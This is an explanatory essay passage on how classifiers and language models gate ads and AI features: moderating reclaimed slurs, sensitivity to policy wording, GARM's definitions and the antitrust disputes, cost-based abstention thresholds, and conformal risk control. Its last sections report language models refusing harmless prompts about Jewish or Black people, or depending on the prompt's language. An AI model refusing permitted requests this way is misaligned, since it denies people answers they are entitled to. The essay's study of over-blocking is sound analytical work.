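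Better instructions can reduce reading errors too. Gligorić and colleagues told GPT-4 that mentioning hateful language does not make a text hateful, showed it examples and had it reason step by step. It then mislabelled 1.6% of replies to hate speech as hateful, down from 8.9%. For misinformation, the equivalent rate fell from 10.2% to 4.2%. It also caught slightly fewer of the truly hateful statements, 78% instead of 80%. Most advertisers and publishers would surely accept that trade.

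### When people disagree about the answer

Those instructions worked because a reply that opposes hate speech clearly isn't hate speech. Slurs that a group has reclaimed are much harder to classify.

Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, asked 21 people to label social media posts containing a slur against a group they belonged to, with 100 posts for each of three slurs. The labels included whether the writer had used the slur in a reclaimed sense and whether the annotator would report the post as hate speech. Agreement between annotators, measured by alpha, was 0.21 for a slur against women, 0.15 for one against gay people and 0.06 for the n-word. Members of the same community agreed less with each other than Oracle did with IAS. Telling them to assume that the writer belonged to the group hardly raised agreement.

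The researchers recruited a small sample from networks of people in AI research. They didn't train the annotators. Training might have raised agreement, but partly by telling the annotators what to answer, and the researchers wanted to know what they thought.

*Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) then tested eight language-model systems on the same posts, with the annotators' majority vote as the correct answer. Chance-corrected agreement with that vote, on a scale much like alpha's, ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses, so a program that always answered "reclaimed" would have been right about 59% of the time. Only two systems did better, both with extra definitions in their instructions. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post, though its makers designed it mainly to screen exchanges between people and chatbots.

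The systems did worst on the n-word and best on the slur against women. Chance and Chang suggest that the software is least able to interpret the language of Black users. That may be true, but the annotators also agreed least on the n-word, and no system can reliably match a majority vote that would change with a few different voters. The models, which included GPT-4o and Llama 3, were fairly old. A newer model might read the posts better, but the annotators' disagreement would still limit how reliably it could match their majority vote.

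Adding definitions of "reclaimed" and "derogatory" to the instructions brought four systems closer to the majority vote and made two worse. It had a larger effect on the explanations, which repeated the wording of the definitions whatever the verdict. ShieldGemma, a moderation model from Google, improved the most after the researchers added a sentence saying that reclaimed language was allowed. Its scores fell for both hateful and reclaimed posts, so part of the gain came from flagging fewer posts of either kind.

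### Writing the policy down

Vendors and platforms can now give a general-purpose model their policy in plain language instead of training a classifier on labelled examples. If classifiers misread context because a category is vague, a better definition seems the obvious remedy.

Palla, Redondo García and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-as-Prompt*, tested how much the wording matters. They work for Spotify, and gave GPT-4o-mini 2,115 text descriptions, all requests for playlists, to sort into categories such as hate and self-harm. More detailed policies improved accuracy on average. But two versions that differed only in punctuation and brevity gave different verdicts on some of the same requests, even though both were right 79% of the time. With 21% errors each, two versions could disagree on up to 42% of requests without any difference in accuracy. A company that checked only the accuracy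 figure would conclude that the edit had changed nothing. (Rewording the input can also change a verdict, which is how a rephrased search can slip past a gate.)

*It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) argues more broadly that written policies alone don't make a general model stable enough for moderation. *Case as Judge* (2026) proposes comparing each new item with precedents instead. A company would then change its policy by relabelling old cases, which avoids the sensitivity to wording. But people still have to decide the cases, and those who disagree about a definition will probably disagree about the cases too.

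Other developers have trained models for this job. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) describes two that label content under whatever policy a developer supplies and show their reasoning. They outperformed a general OpenAI model on the company's own test, according to TechInformed, but large classifiers trained on labelled examples can still do better on some complex risks. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends the models for nuanced subjects where speed matters less than a well-explained label. They would suit brand-safety vendors, which rate most pages before the auction, but would be harder to use on a search engine, where the gate may have to decide while the user waits.

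A visible explanation should help identify the cause of an error, but Chance and Chang's results suggest some caution, since a model can repeat the policy's words without applying them well. Palla and colleagues warn that after a wrong decision it can be hard to tell whether the policy's wording or the model's interpretation was at fault. One way to find out is to have several careful people apply the same policy to the same page. If they agree with each other but not with the software, the software probably misread the page or lacked information the people had. If they disagree, the policy needs revising. Hardly anyone would say that an article about a Samsung phone is about drugs, so a better model should classify it correctly. But whether a botanist's obituary belongs under "death and injury" depends on what advertisers want the category for, and the industry has no agreed definition that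 a model could apply.

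## Who defines "unsafe", and who certifies the classifiers?

The industry tried to agree on a definition. In April 2018, a year after the YouTube boycott, the six largest advertising agency groups formed the Advertiser Protection Bureau within their American trade association, the 4A's. That September, the bureau published a Brand Safety Floor and a suitability framework covering 13 categories, according to Rijo. One agency executive said the groups had agreed to "become one voice, and stop sending potential mixed signals". The quotation comes from a later government complaint against the agencies, described in PPC Land (2026).

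A common definition is useful because an advertiser that buys space on YouTube, Facebook and newspaper sites can't compare their reports if each defines hate speech differently.

In June 2019 the World Federation of Advertisers (WFA) founded GARM, and all six agency groups joined. WFA (2024) traces the decision to the mosque shootings in Christchurch, New Zealand, which the killer streamed live on Facebook. GARM's framework of September 2020 had 11 categories, each with a floor and the three risk tiers described earlier. GARM added a twelfth, misinformation, in June 2022.

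The framework leaves much to the judgment of whoever applies it. It rates discussion of a debated social issue "in negative or partisan context" as high risk, but opinion pieces about partisan advocacy on such an issue as medium risk. A newspaper column attacking a new abortion law seems to fit both. The high-risk entry for spam describes glamorising online piracy, which someone apparently copied from the piracy row by mistake. The wording remained after GARM added a misinformation category.

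GARM asked vendors to adopt its definitions through "clear mapping or overt integration", so a vendor could keep its own categories and decide which of GARM's they matched. The framework includes no labelled articles to check the mapping against. Two vendors could therefore follow GARM and still disagree about the same page, as Oracle and IAS usually did on hate speech.

Misinformation was the hardest category to apply. The floor covers "verifiably false or willfully misleading content" that is directly connected to harm. Software can often detect from the text that an article is about drugs, but checking whether the article is true usually requires outside facts. Agencies turned to companies that rate whole publishers, so a definition of false content became, in practice, a reason to avoid entire sites. According to the complaint, the agency group IPG told its rivals in 2022 that it was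 using NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news outlets, to avoid any source with a failing score.

### GARM closes, and Google redraws its categories

X, formerly Twitter, sued GARM, the WFA and several advertisers on 6 August 2024, accusing them of an illegal boycott. Webster (2024) reported in *The ‘ad cartel’ Elon Musk accused of collusion is shutting down* that the WFA said it couldn't afford to fight the suit and would halt GARM's activities. The WFA confirmed GARM's closure on 9 August.

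In its closing statement, the WFA described GARM's tools as voluntary and credited them with cutting the share of ads beside harmful and illegal content from 6.1% in 2020 to 1.7% in 2023. It gave no source for the figures. Even if they are right, the tools may not account for all of the drop, because the platforms were also changing their own moderation in those years. The figures also don't show how much harmless content lost its ads.

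GARM's definitions remained in use for a while after the organisation closed. According to the complaint, the agency GroupM told its business partners four days after the closure that it would keep to GARM's standards.

On 1 October 2026, Google replaced most of the sensitive categories in Display & Video 360 with its own three "inventory modes" (Maximum, Moderate and Limited) and ten content themes, all of which it originally built for YouTube. Google said that the old settings duplicated the new ones, and that ads on websites, television apps and audio would now get the same machine-learning protection as ads on YouTube. Rijo (2026), in *Google drops DV360 sensitive categories, leaving 3 tiers and 10 themes*, points out that the announcement didn't map the old categories to the new themes. An advertiser whose contract bars one kind of content may therefore have to block more or less than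 the contract requires.

In an earlier roadmap, Google warned that ads would run without restrictions for advertisers who didn't move to the new controls. Google said in the later notice that the new controls apply automatically. This is safer for advertisers who missed the news, but it also replaced their choices with Google's definitions.

One old setting survived, the exclusion of content that Google has not yet rated, so a newspaper's newest stories can still lose bids.

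### What a certificate covers

Two industry bodies check the companies that apply these definitions. The Trustworthy Accountability Group (TAG) certifies that a company follows a set of brand-safety procedures. The Media Rating Council (MRC), an American body that oversees audits of advertising measurement, accredits vendors based on how they measure and what they disclose about their measurement.

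TAG launched its brand-safety certificate in September 2020 with more than 110 companies already certified, which suggests it mostly recognised procedures that large companies already had. An agency with no rule for updating its exclusion lists will make avoidable mistakes, but a company can follow every procedure and still buy ratings from a classifier that mistakes breast cancer articles for pornography.

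The MRC focuses more on measurement. Its 2012 guidelines, written with the online advertising trade body IAB, covered site context, geography and fraud, but did not contain the word "safety". A 2018 supplement set requirements for analysing images, video and audio. The MRC has also restricted brand-safety claims by vendors that rate only whole properties, such as sites or apps.

This restriction makes sense because a reasonable rating for the whole of Fandom could still fail to warn an advertiser about a page with a slur as its title. But the restriction only limits what a vendor may claim, and an advertiser can presumably still buy ads based on whole-site ratings.

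Accreditation also covers only certain products on certain devices. Google's accreditation for its inventory modes applies to YouTube on computers and phones but not on television sets, although advertisers on television apps have had to rely on those modes since October. Outside brand-safety vendors can't check audio ad placements in Google's system.

A newspaper cannot learn from either the certificate or the accreditation what share of its harmless articles a vendor wrongly marks as unsafe. A vendor could document its method, apply it consistently and disclose its limits, and still rate most obituaries as unsuitable. A published error rate for news, based on articles labelled by people outside the company, would be far more useful to a publisher than another certificate or accreditation.

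### Companies that grade themselves

Without such a test, advertisers depend on what vendors and platforms report about themselves. Suppose 20 of 1,000 pages are vile, and a vendor's classifier blocks 10 of them and 100 harmless pages. One ad then runs on each of the other 890 pages, 10 of which are vile.

If the vendor uses the same classifier to check where the ads ran, it will report that 100% of them appeared on safe pages. The 10 vile pages count as safe because the classifier rated them safe, and the 100 harmless pages are left out because no ads ran there. The multinational that Adalytics studied had received a report of 100% safety like this one.

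An accurate outside check would show that 98.9% of the ads ran on safe pages, only slightly more than the 98% that would have done so without a classifier.

The same arithmetic applies to platforms. In 2024 Google described YouTube as "99% brand safe" by GARM's floor, with an error rate under 1%. That may well be true, but an advertiser would also need to know how safe YouTube would be without the filter, and a creator would want to know how many harmless videos the filter had kept ads away from. Google also said that its existing rules for which videos can earn money closely match GARM's categories. This makes the comparison convenient, but Google wrote those rules, enforces them and counts the errors.

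GARM tried to make the tiers more transparent. WFA's *Inventory Tier Mapping Documents* (2023) introduced a voluntary template on which platforms and vendors could state what kinds of content each of their tiers contains. The companies filled it in themselves. An advertiser could learn from it that a tier was supposed to exclude graphic violence, but not whether the software had found it.

Platforms and verification vendors have different reasons to be biased. A platform that rates its own pages loses revenue whenever it blocks an ad, which gives it a reason to be lenient. X, for example, now uses its own AI model, Grok, to score content for brand safety, and PPC Land reports that X hopes to recover an estimated $1.18 billion in lost advertising revenue. A verification vendor works for the advertiser. It loses little by blocking a news article, but a bad placement can lose it a client, so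 it is more likely to block too much. Either can report a high safety rate, and nobody in this arrangement represents the newspaper.

### A boycott or a free choice?

The political dispute is mostly about whether companies may decide together where not to advertise. Under American law, a company can generally refuse to buy ads from any outlet for any reason, but an agreement among competitors to refuse may be illegal if it harms competition.

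X's lawsuit accused the WFA and companies including Mars, CVS and Colgate-Palmolive of organising a boycott after Elon Musk bought the platform. Judge Jane Boyle dismissed the suit on 26 March 2026. She found that X had not shown harm from an antitrust violation, even if its revenue fell or it had to cut prices, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s X Loses Suit Claiming Advertiser Boycott of Platform* (2026). In its appeal brief, X calls the alleged conduct "an unusually brazen group boycott", according to MediaPost's *Musk Urges Court To Revive 'Brazen' Suit Against 10 Advertisers* (2026).

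The judge reasoned that the companies had not tried to stop X from selling space to anyone else. They had "merely decided that they would not buy from X", as MediaPost's *Musk Taps Former U.S. Solicitor General To Represent X* (2026) quotes her. She didn't find that they had acted separately. A judge at that stage takes the plaintiff's allegations as true, and she referred to the "conspiring advertisers".

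Law professor John Yun disputes this requirement in a brief supporting X, *Brief for Amicus Curiae, Professor John Yun in Support of Appellant* (2026). He argues that when members of a trade association bargain jointly with a trading partner, they harm that partner directly, whether or not one of its competitors took part. The US Justice Department also backs X's appeal, according to MediaPost's *DOJ Backs Musk Push To Revive Case Against Advertisers* (2026). The American Antitrust Institute (AAI) asked the appeals court to clarify the doctrine and took no position on whether the alleged boycott harmed competition.

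Winning that legal point would not prove that a boycott took place, because advertisers can leave at the same time for the same reason without agreeing to do so. In November 2023, the watchdog Media Matters reported that major brands' ads were appearing beside pro-Nazi posts on X, and several large companies then paused their spending. Each could have made that decision on its own in response to the report. Mars, CVS, Nestlé and others argue that X sued only because it lost customers to competitors after Musk took over, according to Law360's *Brands Urge 5th Circ. Not To Revive X's Ad Boycott Suit*.

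The WFA settled with X on 29 July 2026. Engadget's *X and an advertising trade group settle a legal dispute* (2026) reports that the WFA agreed not to revive GARM or start anything similar. X's appeal against the remaining advertisers was still before the Fifth Circuit in November. JURIST's *US federal judge dismisses Trump-tied media company’s antitrust lawsuit* reports that a court in the same Texas district also dismissed a similar suit by the video platform Rumble against the WFA and others, but left Rumble free to refile.

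### The Commission's orders

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, has had more success against the agencies. It first acted when Omnicom wanted to buy IPG for $13.5 billion. The final order, approved on 26 September 2025, stops Omnicom from denying advertising money to publishers because of their political or ideological viewpoint. The order makes an exception where an advertiser gives an "express and individualized" instruction, and it imposes a compliance monitor (FTC, 2025).

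In April 2026 the FTC and eight states sued WPP, Publicis and Dentsu, and announced settlements with all three the same day. Havas followed in June, so all six of the original agency groups are now under an order. A court has approved all four settlements (FTC, 2026). These orders bar the agencies from agreeing on common brand-safety standards. Because the agencies settled, no court has decided whether the allegations were true.

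The FTC argues that agencies should compete over brand safety as they do over price. In 2023 the six groups handled about $81 billion of the $155 billion in American media billings. If they all use the same floor, an advertiser can't easily get a better standard by changing agency, and a publisher below the floor loses access to about half the market.

The internal messages in the complaint are awkward for the agencies. A GroupM executive described GARM as a place where rivals could "check their competitive relationships at the door". The complaint also alleges that GARM's leader suggested adding "willfully misleading" to the misinformation definition with the conservative site Breitbart in mind. In the message that PPC Land quotes, the leader calls Breitbart "an example given" of the need for the change. The message shows that people were thinking about a particular publisher when they wrote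 the rule, but it is weaker evidence that they wrote the rule to punish that publisher.

GARM's framework supports parts of both accounts. It says marketers should use the definitions to set their own standards, which fits the WFA's description of a voluntary tool. But it also says that members "will adopt these shared principles" and that agencies will use them to guide investment across the agency, so an advertiser could easily have ended up using the floor without ever having thought about it.

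The evidence of harm is weaker. The complaint says that conservative publishers' ad sales fell dramatically around the time GARM added misinformation to the floor. The timing is suggestive, but many clients may have wanted to avoid those publishers anyway. A comparison of agencies that adopted the category early with those that adopted it late would have been more convincing.

Critics of the orders object that the government is now deciding what private companies may consider. Elise Phillips of the advocacy group Public Knowledge said the Omnicom order "polices lawful expressive conduct by advertisers and agencies", according to MediaPost's *FTC Gives Final Omnicom/IPG Approval, Imposes Ideological Restrictions* (2025). Public Knowledge's *The FTC’s Consent Order in the Omnicom Ad Agency Merger* adds that the order ignores the merger's more likely effects on competition.

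This objection has some merit, especially for news. According to U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *Andrew Ferguson targets news media as FTC chair* (2025), the 2026 settlement stops agencies from directing clients' money based on views about "the veracity of news reporting" or adherence to journalistic standards, unless the client explicitly asks. Read literally, the settlement would also stop an agency from favouring careful newspapers on its own initiative.

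The FTC also demanded records from groups that rate or criticise publishers. In August 2025 a judge temporarily blocked its demand to Media Matters, calling the case "a straightforward First Amendment violation". In April 2026 the FTC withdrew that demand and similar ones to NewsGuard and the Global Disinformation Index, a British ratings service. It said its settlement with the agencies had resolved the issues. Media Matters dropped its case in May after the FTC promised not to send it a substantially similar demand.

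NewsGuard is still fighting the Omnicom condition. A judge denied NewsGuard a preliminary injunction because it had not shown irreparable harm, and the company appealed. At the October 2026 hearing, the appeals judges asked its lawyer what harm the FTC's investigation and the merger settlement had caused, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*.

The outcome of these cases will probably affect most newspapers less than has been argued. The floor covers little that an ordinary newspaper publishes, and the FTC's orders let each advertiser keep using keyword lists and excluding the higher tiers. An advertiser can also still write its own standard, as the British government has. UK Government Communications' *SAFER framework for digital brand safety* has five principles, including safety and freedom of speech.

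## Where should the threshold lie, and who bears the cost?

An advertiser that writes its own standard still has to decide how much risk to accept. Suppose its software estimates a 3% chance that an article is unfit for its ads. Whether 3% is too high depends on how much harm a bad placement would do and what the advertiser would give up by not advertising there, so no definition of "unfit" can settle the question.

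### The cost rule

Let *p* be the probability that running the ad or the feature does harm, *H* the cost of that harm, and *B* the value lost by blocking a case that would have been fine. Count blocking as zero, since it leaves everyone where they started. Running then gains *B* with probability 1 − *p* and loses *H* with probability *p*, so the gate should block when the expected loss is larger than the expected gain:

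*pH* > (1 − *p*)*B*, or equivalently *p* > *B* / (*B* + *H*)

If the harm from a bad run equals the benefit of a good one, the threshold is a 50% chance of harm. If the harm is 99 times the benefit, the threshold is 1%.

The rule goes back to C. K. Chow, who worked out in two papers on pattern recognition, published in 1957 and 1970, when a machine should reject an input instead of guessing what it is. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) gives Chow's threshold as (*w*<sub>r</sub> − *w*<sub>c</sub>)/(*w*<sub>e</sub> − *w*<sub>c</sub>), where *w*<sub>r</sub>, *w*<sub>c</sub> and *w*<sub>e</sub> are the costs of rejecting, being right and being wrong. Setting these to 0, −*B* and *H* gives the formula above.

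*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) recommends measuring every outcome from the situation before the decision, because people easily mix baselines. A designer might add *B* for each good run and also subtract *B* for each wrong block. That counts the same value twice and gives a threshold of 2*B*/(2*B* + *H*), which is almost double the correct threshold when *H* is much larger than *B*.

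*B* and *H* can also vary from case to case. In one of Elkan's examples, a bank that approves a card payment loses the full amount if the payment is fraudulent and earns 2% if it is honest. Refusing a fraudulent payment gains the bank $20, while refusing an honest one costs it $20 because the customer is annoyed. The bank should therefore refuse a $1,000 payment once the chance of fraud passes about 4%, but a $50 payment only above 23%. Similarly, a gate for news polls should be much stricter with a report of a death than with one of a football transfer, even if the software's confidence is the same for both.

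This assumes *p* is calibrated, meaning that about 2% of the pages scored at 2% are unfit. The scores don't have to be right everywhere. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that if the cut-off is 0.8, it makes no difference whether the true probability is 0.88 or 0.96. But when the harm is rare and expensive, the gate has to distinguish a risk of 0.1% from one of 2%, and checking whether it can takes thousands of labelled pages.

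*Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors. The paper proposes a separate threshold for each class of input, which worked better on remote-sensing images. A brand-safety vendor whose software overestimates the risk of crime stories but not of sports stories could likewise set a different threshold for each.

One common source of bad probabilities is easy to correct. Engineers often train a classifier on equal numbers of good and bad examples, although bad ones are rare in practice. Elkan proves how to adjust the score. If *b* is the share of bad cases in training and *b*′ the share in use, the corrected probability *p*′ satisfies:

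*p*′/(1 − *p*′) = *p*/(1 − *p*) × [*b*′/(1 − *b*′)] ÷ [*b*/(1 − *b*)]

If half the training pages are bad but only 1% of real pages are, a score of 95% means a risk of about 16% after correcting for this difference. The correction works if bad pages are rarer or more common than in training but otherwise look the same.

### When someone else bears the loss

Suppose a bad placement costs an advertiser 100. If its software rejects a good page, the advertiser loses only 0.1, because it can buy a similar slot elsewhere, but the publisher loses 1.9. These numbers are invented, though the publishers' complaints suggest the imbalance is real.

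If the advertiser counts only its own losses, it blocks when the risk is above 0.1/100.1, or about 0.1%. If it also counted the publisher's losses, the threshold would be 2/102, or about 2%. The advertiser therefore rejects every page with a risk between 0.1% and 2%, even though running the ad would make the two better off in total.

If an advertiser rejects 1,000 articles that each have a 1% risk, about 990 of them are harmless, even though the classifier's 1% estimate was correct. A model that could pick out the other 10 would help. A different threshold would also help, but the advertiser has little reason to want one.

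In principle, the publisher could compensate the advertiser for the risk with a discount. On one of these articles, the advertiser expects to lose about 0.9 by running the ad and the publisher expects to gain about 1.9, so a discount of 1.2, for example, would leave both better off. In practice, a DSP that declines to bid doesn't send the price at which it would have accepted.

The 2% threshold may not be right for society, though. If the advertiser spends the money on another site, that site gains some of what the newspaper lost, and society's loss is whatever difference the money would have made to the journalism. Someone who thinks a cooking site would use the money just as well should put the threshold closer to the advertiser's 0.1%.

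The threshold may also be lower because the person choosing it has even less to lose from a wrong block than the company does. Bedir Aydemir of News UK suggested that a marketer could be fired over a bad placement but never over a missed article. If so, *B* is practically zero for that marketer, and so is the threshold. Advertisers may also overestimate *H*, which would lower the threshold too. The experiments on ordinary news found little or no harm to familiar brands, and if *H* were 10 instead of 100, the threshold counting both losses would be about 17%.

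With AI features, the imbalance can work in the opposite direction. Suppose a poll like the one beside the Guardian's story does harm of 100, but Microsoft bears only 10 of that because readers blame the newspaper. If a good poll is worth 2, Microsoft would block polls only when the chance of harm exceeds 17%, but the right threshold is 2%. We should expect a company to over-block when it bears most of the harm and little of the lost value, and to under-block when the reverse is true.

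### Rare harms and wrong blocks

In the earlier example of 1,000 news articles, most blocks were wrong because unfit articles were rare. Whether such a gate is still worth having depends on how the harm from wrong blocks compares with the harm the gate prevents. For example, a gate might receive 1,000,000 requests, of which it should block 1%. It catches 95% of those and wrongly blocks 5% of the rest.

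| | The gate lets it run | The gate blocks it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Running it would be fine** | 940,500 | 49,500 | 990,000 |
| **The gate should block it** | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

Of the 59,000 blocks, 84% are wrong, but with *B* = 2 and *H* = 100 the wrong blocks lose 99,000 in benefit while the right ones prevent 950,000 in harm. The gate is better than no gate as long as the harm from a bad run is more than about 5.2 times the benefit of a good one. This is very probably true for a poll beside a news story, which few readers would miss, but it may not be for a tool that offers crisis support to someone in distress, because the lost benefit can be as large as any harm the gate prevents.

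Under the cost rule, a gate with a threshold of 2% should block even pages that have about a 98% chance of being harmless. A high share of wrong blocks is therefore weak evidence, on its own, that the threshold is too low. Any argument that advertisers block too much also has to address the costs.

The table also helps in choosing what to improve. Catching the last 500 bad requests would save 50,000. Halving the 5% false-positive rate would prevent 24,750 wrong blocks and save 49,500, almost the same amount. The engineers would probably hear far more about the 500 missed requests than about the wrong blocks.

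### Coverage and risk

The cost rule needs values for *B* and *H*, and many companies don't have them. Research on abstention often leaves the costs out and describes only which results are possible.

El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, define the two standard measures. Let *g*(*x*) be 1 if the system accepts input *x* and 0 if it rejects it, and let ℓ be the loss on that input, here 1 if running does harm and 0 otherwise. Then:

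- coverage is the average of *g*, the share of inputs that the system accepts;
- selective risk is the average of ℓ × *g* divided by coverage, which is the share of accepted inputs that go wrong.

In the example above, running everything gives 100% coverage and 1% risk. The gate reduces coverage to 94.1% and risk to about 0.05%.

A risk-coverage curve plots risk against coverage, the share of inputs on which the feature runs. When everything runs, the risk is the base rate. Lowering the threshold blocks the highest-scoring inputs first, so risk falls steeply if the scores are good. Once nearly all the remaining inputs are harmless, the curve flattens, and blocking more of them reduces risk very little. A gate that blocked at random would reduce coverage without reducing risk, so its curve would be flat.

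A gate can always reach zero risk by rejecting everything. El-Yaniv and Wiener showed that a system can guarantee zero risk and still accept some inputs if one of a finite list of candidate rules is exactly right. The system accepts only the inputs to which all the rules that fit the training data give the same label, and with enough training data it rejects very little. But for some common kinds of classifier with infinitely many candidates, they found cases in which any system that guarantees zero risk must reject everything. They also assumed that every input has one correct label. People disagree about how to label reclaimed slurs and obituaries, so a guarantee of zero risk would mean little for that content.

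For a less ambitious target, Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives the minimum share of inputs that any method must reject. If a share *m* of all inputs would go wrong and the target risk is *r*, that minimum is (*m* − *r*)/(1 − *r*). A perfect ranking would achieve it by rejecting only bad inputs. For the gate in the table, the minimum is about 9,500 requests, but the gate blocked 59,000 to reach the same risk. It blocked the other 49,500 because its scores are imperfect, and no choice of threshold can avoid this at that risk.

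When a model is often wrong, an abstention gate has to withhold many answers to reach a low error rate, even if it ranks them perfectly by risk. On one hard set of questions, Kotte's models were wrong about 80% of the time, so reducing the error rate to 10% on the questions they answered would have meant refusing at least 78% of the set.

A low risk alone is weak evidence that a gate works well. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares a model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right with one that answers 80% and gets 90% right. The first answers only 0.05% of all questions wrongly, compared with 8% for the second, but it also answers only about 5% correctly, compared with 72%. These figures don't show which model is better at choosing when to answer, because the second might also get 99% right if it answered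 only the 5% of questions it was most confident about. The paper therefore compares systems at equal coverage, meaning that they answer the same share of questions.

### A threshold outside the model

Some developers train a language model to abstain instead of adding a separate gate, which makes the threshold hard to move. According to Zhang and colleagues, a model trained this way has one built-in answer rate, and retraining one such system, TruthRL, with different rewards for abstaining barely changed that rate.

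In one experiment, researchers trained a model only to answer accurately, then put an adjustable threshold on a separate confidence score. When both models answered the same share of questions, its error rate averaged 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL's, and it did better in 17 of 27 comparisons. This modest improvement suggests that a developer can keep an adjustable threshold without giving up accuracy, at least on the factual questions tested.

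Telling a model the penalty for mistakes doesn't work well either. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) offered models one point for a correct answer, nothing for abstaining and a penalty of λ for a wrong answer. This is the cost rule with *B* = 1 and *H* = λ, so a model should answer only if its confidence is at least λ/(1 + λ), which is 99% when the penalty is 100. The researchers varied the penalty from 0.1 to 100, and the models kept answering almost every question.

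They then applied the rule outside the model, using the confidence that each model had stated. With penalties of 10 or more on HLE, a set of very hard questions, this raised Gemini 3 Flash's average score, scaled by the penalty, from −0.52 to −0.17. All ten models in the published results improved, but all still scored below zero, the score for never answering, because they were poorly calibrated. Gemini 3 Flash stated an average confidence of 89% on questions it often got wrong, and even the right formula gives poor results when *p* is badly inflated. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may respond to penalties better, but a company would still want to be able to change the threshold without retraining.

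### Guarantees when the inputs change

Several recent methods set the threshold from a target error rate instead of from costs. The developer collects labelled examples, known as a calibration set, measures the error rate among accepted inputs at each threshold, and adds a margin for chance error in the sample. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) then picks the loosest threshold at which the error rate plus the margin meets the target. The margin matters for rare harms. If the gate accepts 300 examples and none is harmful, the true rate of harm could still be almost 1%, at 95% confidence.

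The guarantee depends on future inputs resembling the calibration set, but the news regularly introduces topics that the set doesn't cover. For example, a threshold calibrated in December 2019 would have been based on a set with no articles about the new coronavirus.

To test what happens when the inputs change, Kotte calibrated thresholds on one dataset and used them on another. The error rate exceeded its 10% target in 14 of 16 cases, and continually adjusting the threshold in response to observed errors still left 14 failures. The test was harsh, since the models were wrong on at least 40% of the new data before any abstention. When the data changed gradually, the same kind of adjustment cut failures from 15 of 25 to 1 of 25.

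Kotte traces the failures to missing feedback. A system that observes errors only on the inputs it accepted can't guarantee its risk under arbitrary change, unless it accepts nothing. A monitor that also received the outcomes for rejected inputs met the target in all 16 moves, because it abstained whenever it couldn't confirm that the risk was within the target. On easier data it still let through 65% to 97% of inputs. Most gates in use get feedback only on the inputs they accept. To get the rest, a company has to find out what would have happened on the inputs it blocked.

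*Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) proves that when inputs change, the expected share with a wrong answer can rise by no more than the largest difference between the probabilities that the old and new input distributions assign to any event. This limit is loose: if the difference is 5 percentage points and the target was 1%, the guarantee is now 6%. That might be acceptable for trivia questions, but it is almost no guarantee against placing an ad beside a racial slur.

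A developer who knows how the inputs have changed can reweight the calibration set. If stories about earthquakes become ten times as common, each one in the set counts ten times. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) warns that large weights may require much more calibration data, because the estimate then depends heavily on a few examples. Reweighting can't account for a subject that is missing from the set.

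### Whose inputs the gate blocks

An average can hide large differences between groups. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) tested abstention on five image and text datasets where models tend to rely on misleading shortcuts. When the models abstained on their least confident predictions, average accuracy rose on all five datasets, but the group with the lowest accuracy improved much less, or not at all.

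When a model abstained on half the examples in a test of whether one sentence follows from another, its accuracy on the worst group rose from 65% to 75%. Accuracy on the second-worst group rose from 77% to 95%, so the gap between the two groups grew from 12 points to 20. A model that predicted hair colour in celebrity photos, using gender as a shortcut, became less accurate on its worst group as it abstained more.

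Abstention removes the predictions a model is unsure about, so it misses the errors a model makes confidently because it has learned a shortcut. Jones and colleagues prove that, when a group's confidence margins follow a fairly common kind of symmetrical distribution, abstaining more raises the group's accuracy if it starts above 50% and lowers it if it starts below. Brand-safety software can fail in the same way. If a classifier has learned that "lesbian" signals adult content, it may give a harmless PinkNews article such a high score that a small change in the threshold won't bring the ads back.

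Training the models to do well on their worst group largely fixed the problem, though this requires knowing which group each training example belongs to. A developer can also set a separate threshold for each group. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) found that a single threshold exceeded its error limit in up to 47% of trials when the mix of groups changed. Their groups were defined by subject and difficulty, not by who was asking. In the two main tests, separate thresholds eliminated these violations, but coverage fell by 22 to 37 percentage points, so many more questions went unanswered.

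Jones and colleagues measured accuracy among accepted inputs and left the fairness of coverage to later work. In language models, coverage is often unequal. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) tested 21 open models and found that Llama 3.1 8B refused about 16% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people. A related model refused to respond to someone who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that, among religious groups, refusal rates were highest for Jews and Muslims and lowest for Taoists.

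Refusal rates can also vary with the language of the prompt. *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 refused 169 neutral prompts in English and none in Swahili. Nearly 18% of the English prompts containing "Black person" got a refusal. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) cites a study in which Google's earlier chatbot Bard refused 90% of queries about Vladimir Putin in Russian but only 19% in English. In these cases the model itself refused, rather than a separate gate, but the user gets no answer either way.

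Under the cost rule, if an offensive output about a minority does more harm than one about a majority, *H* is larger and the threshold should be lower. But the people who most often write about being Jewish or Black are Jewish or Black themselves, so a wrong block also harms them more, and *B* is larger too. A designer who raises *H* for such subjects and leaves *B* alone will over-block the people the gate was supposed to protect.

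Standard bias tests can miss unequal refusal rates between groups because they often discard refusals before scoring the answers, as *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) points out. A model that answered politely about every group but refused questions about one of them far more often could pass.

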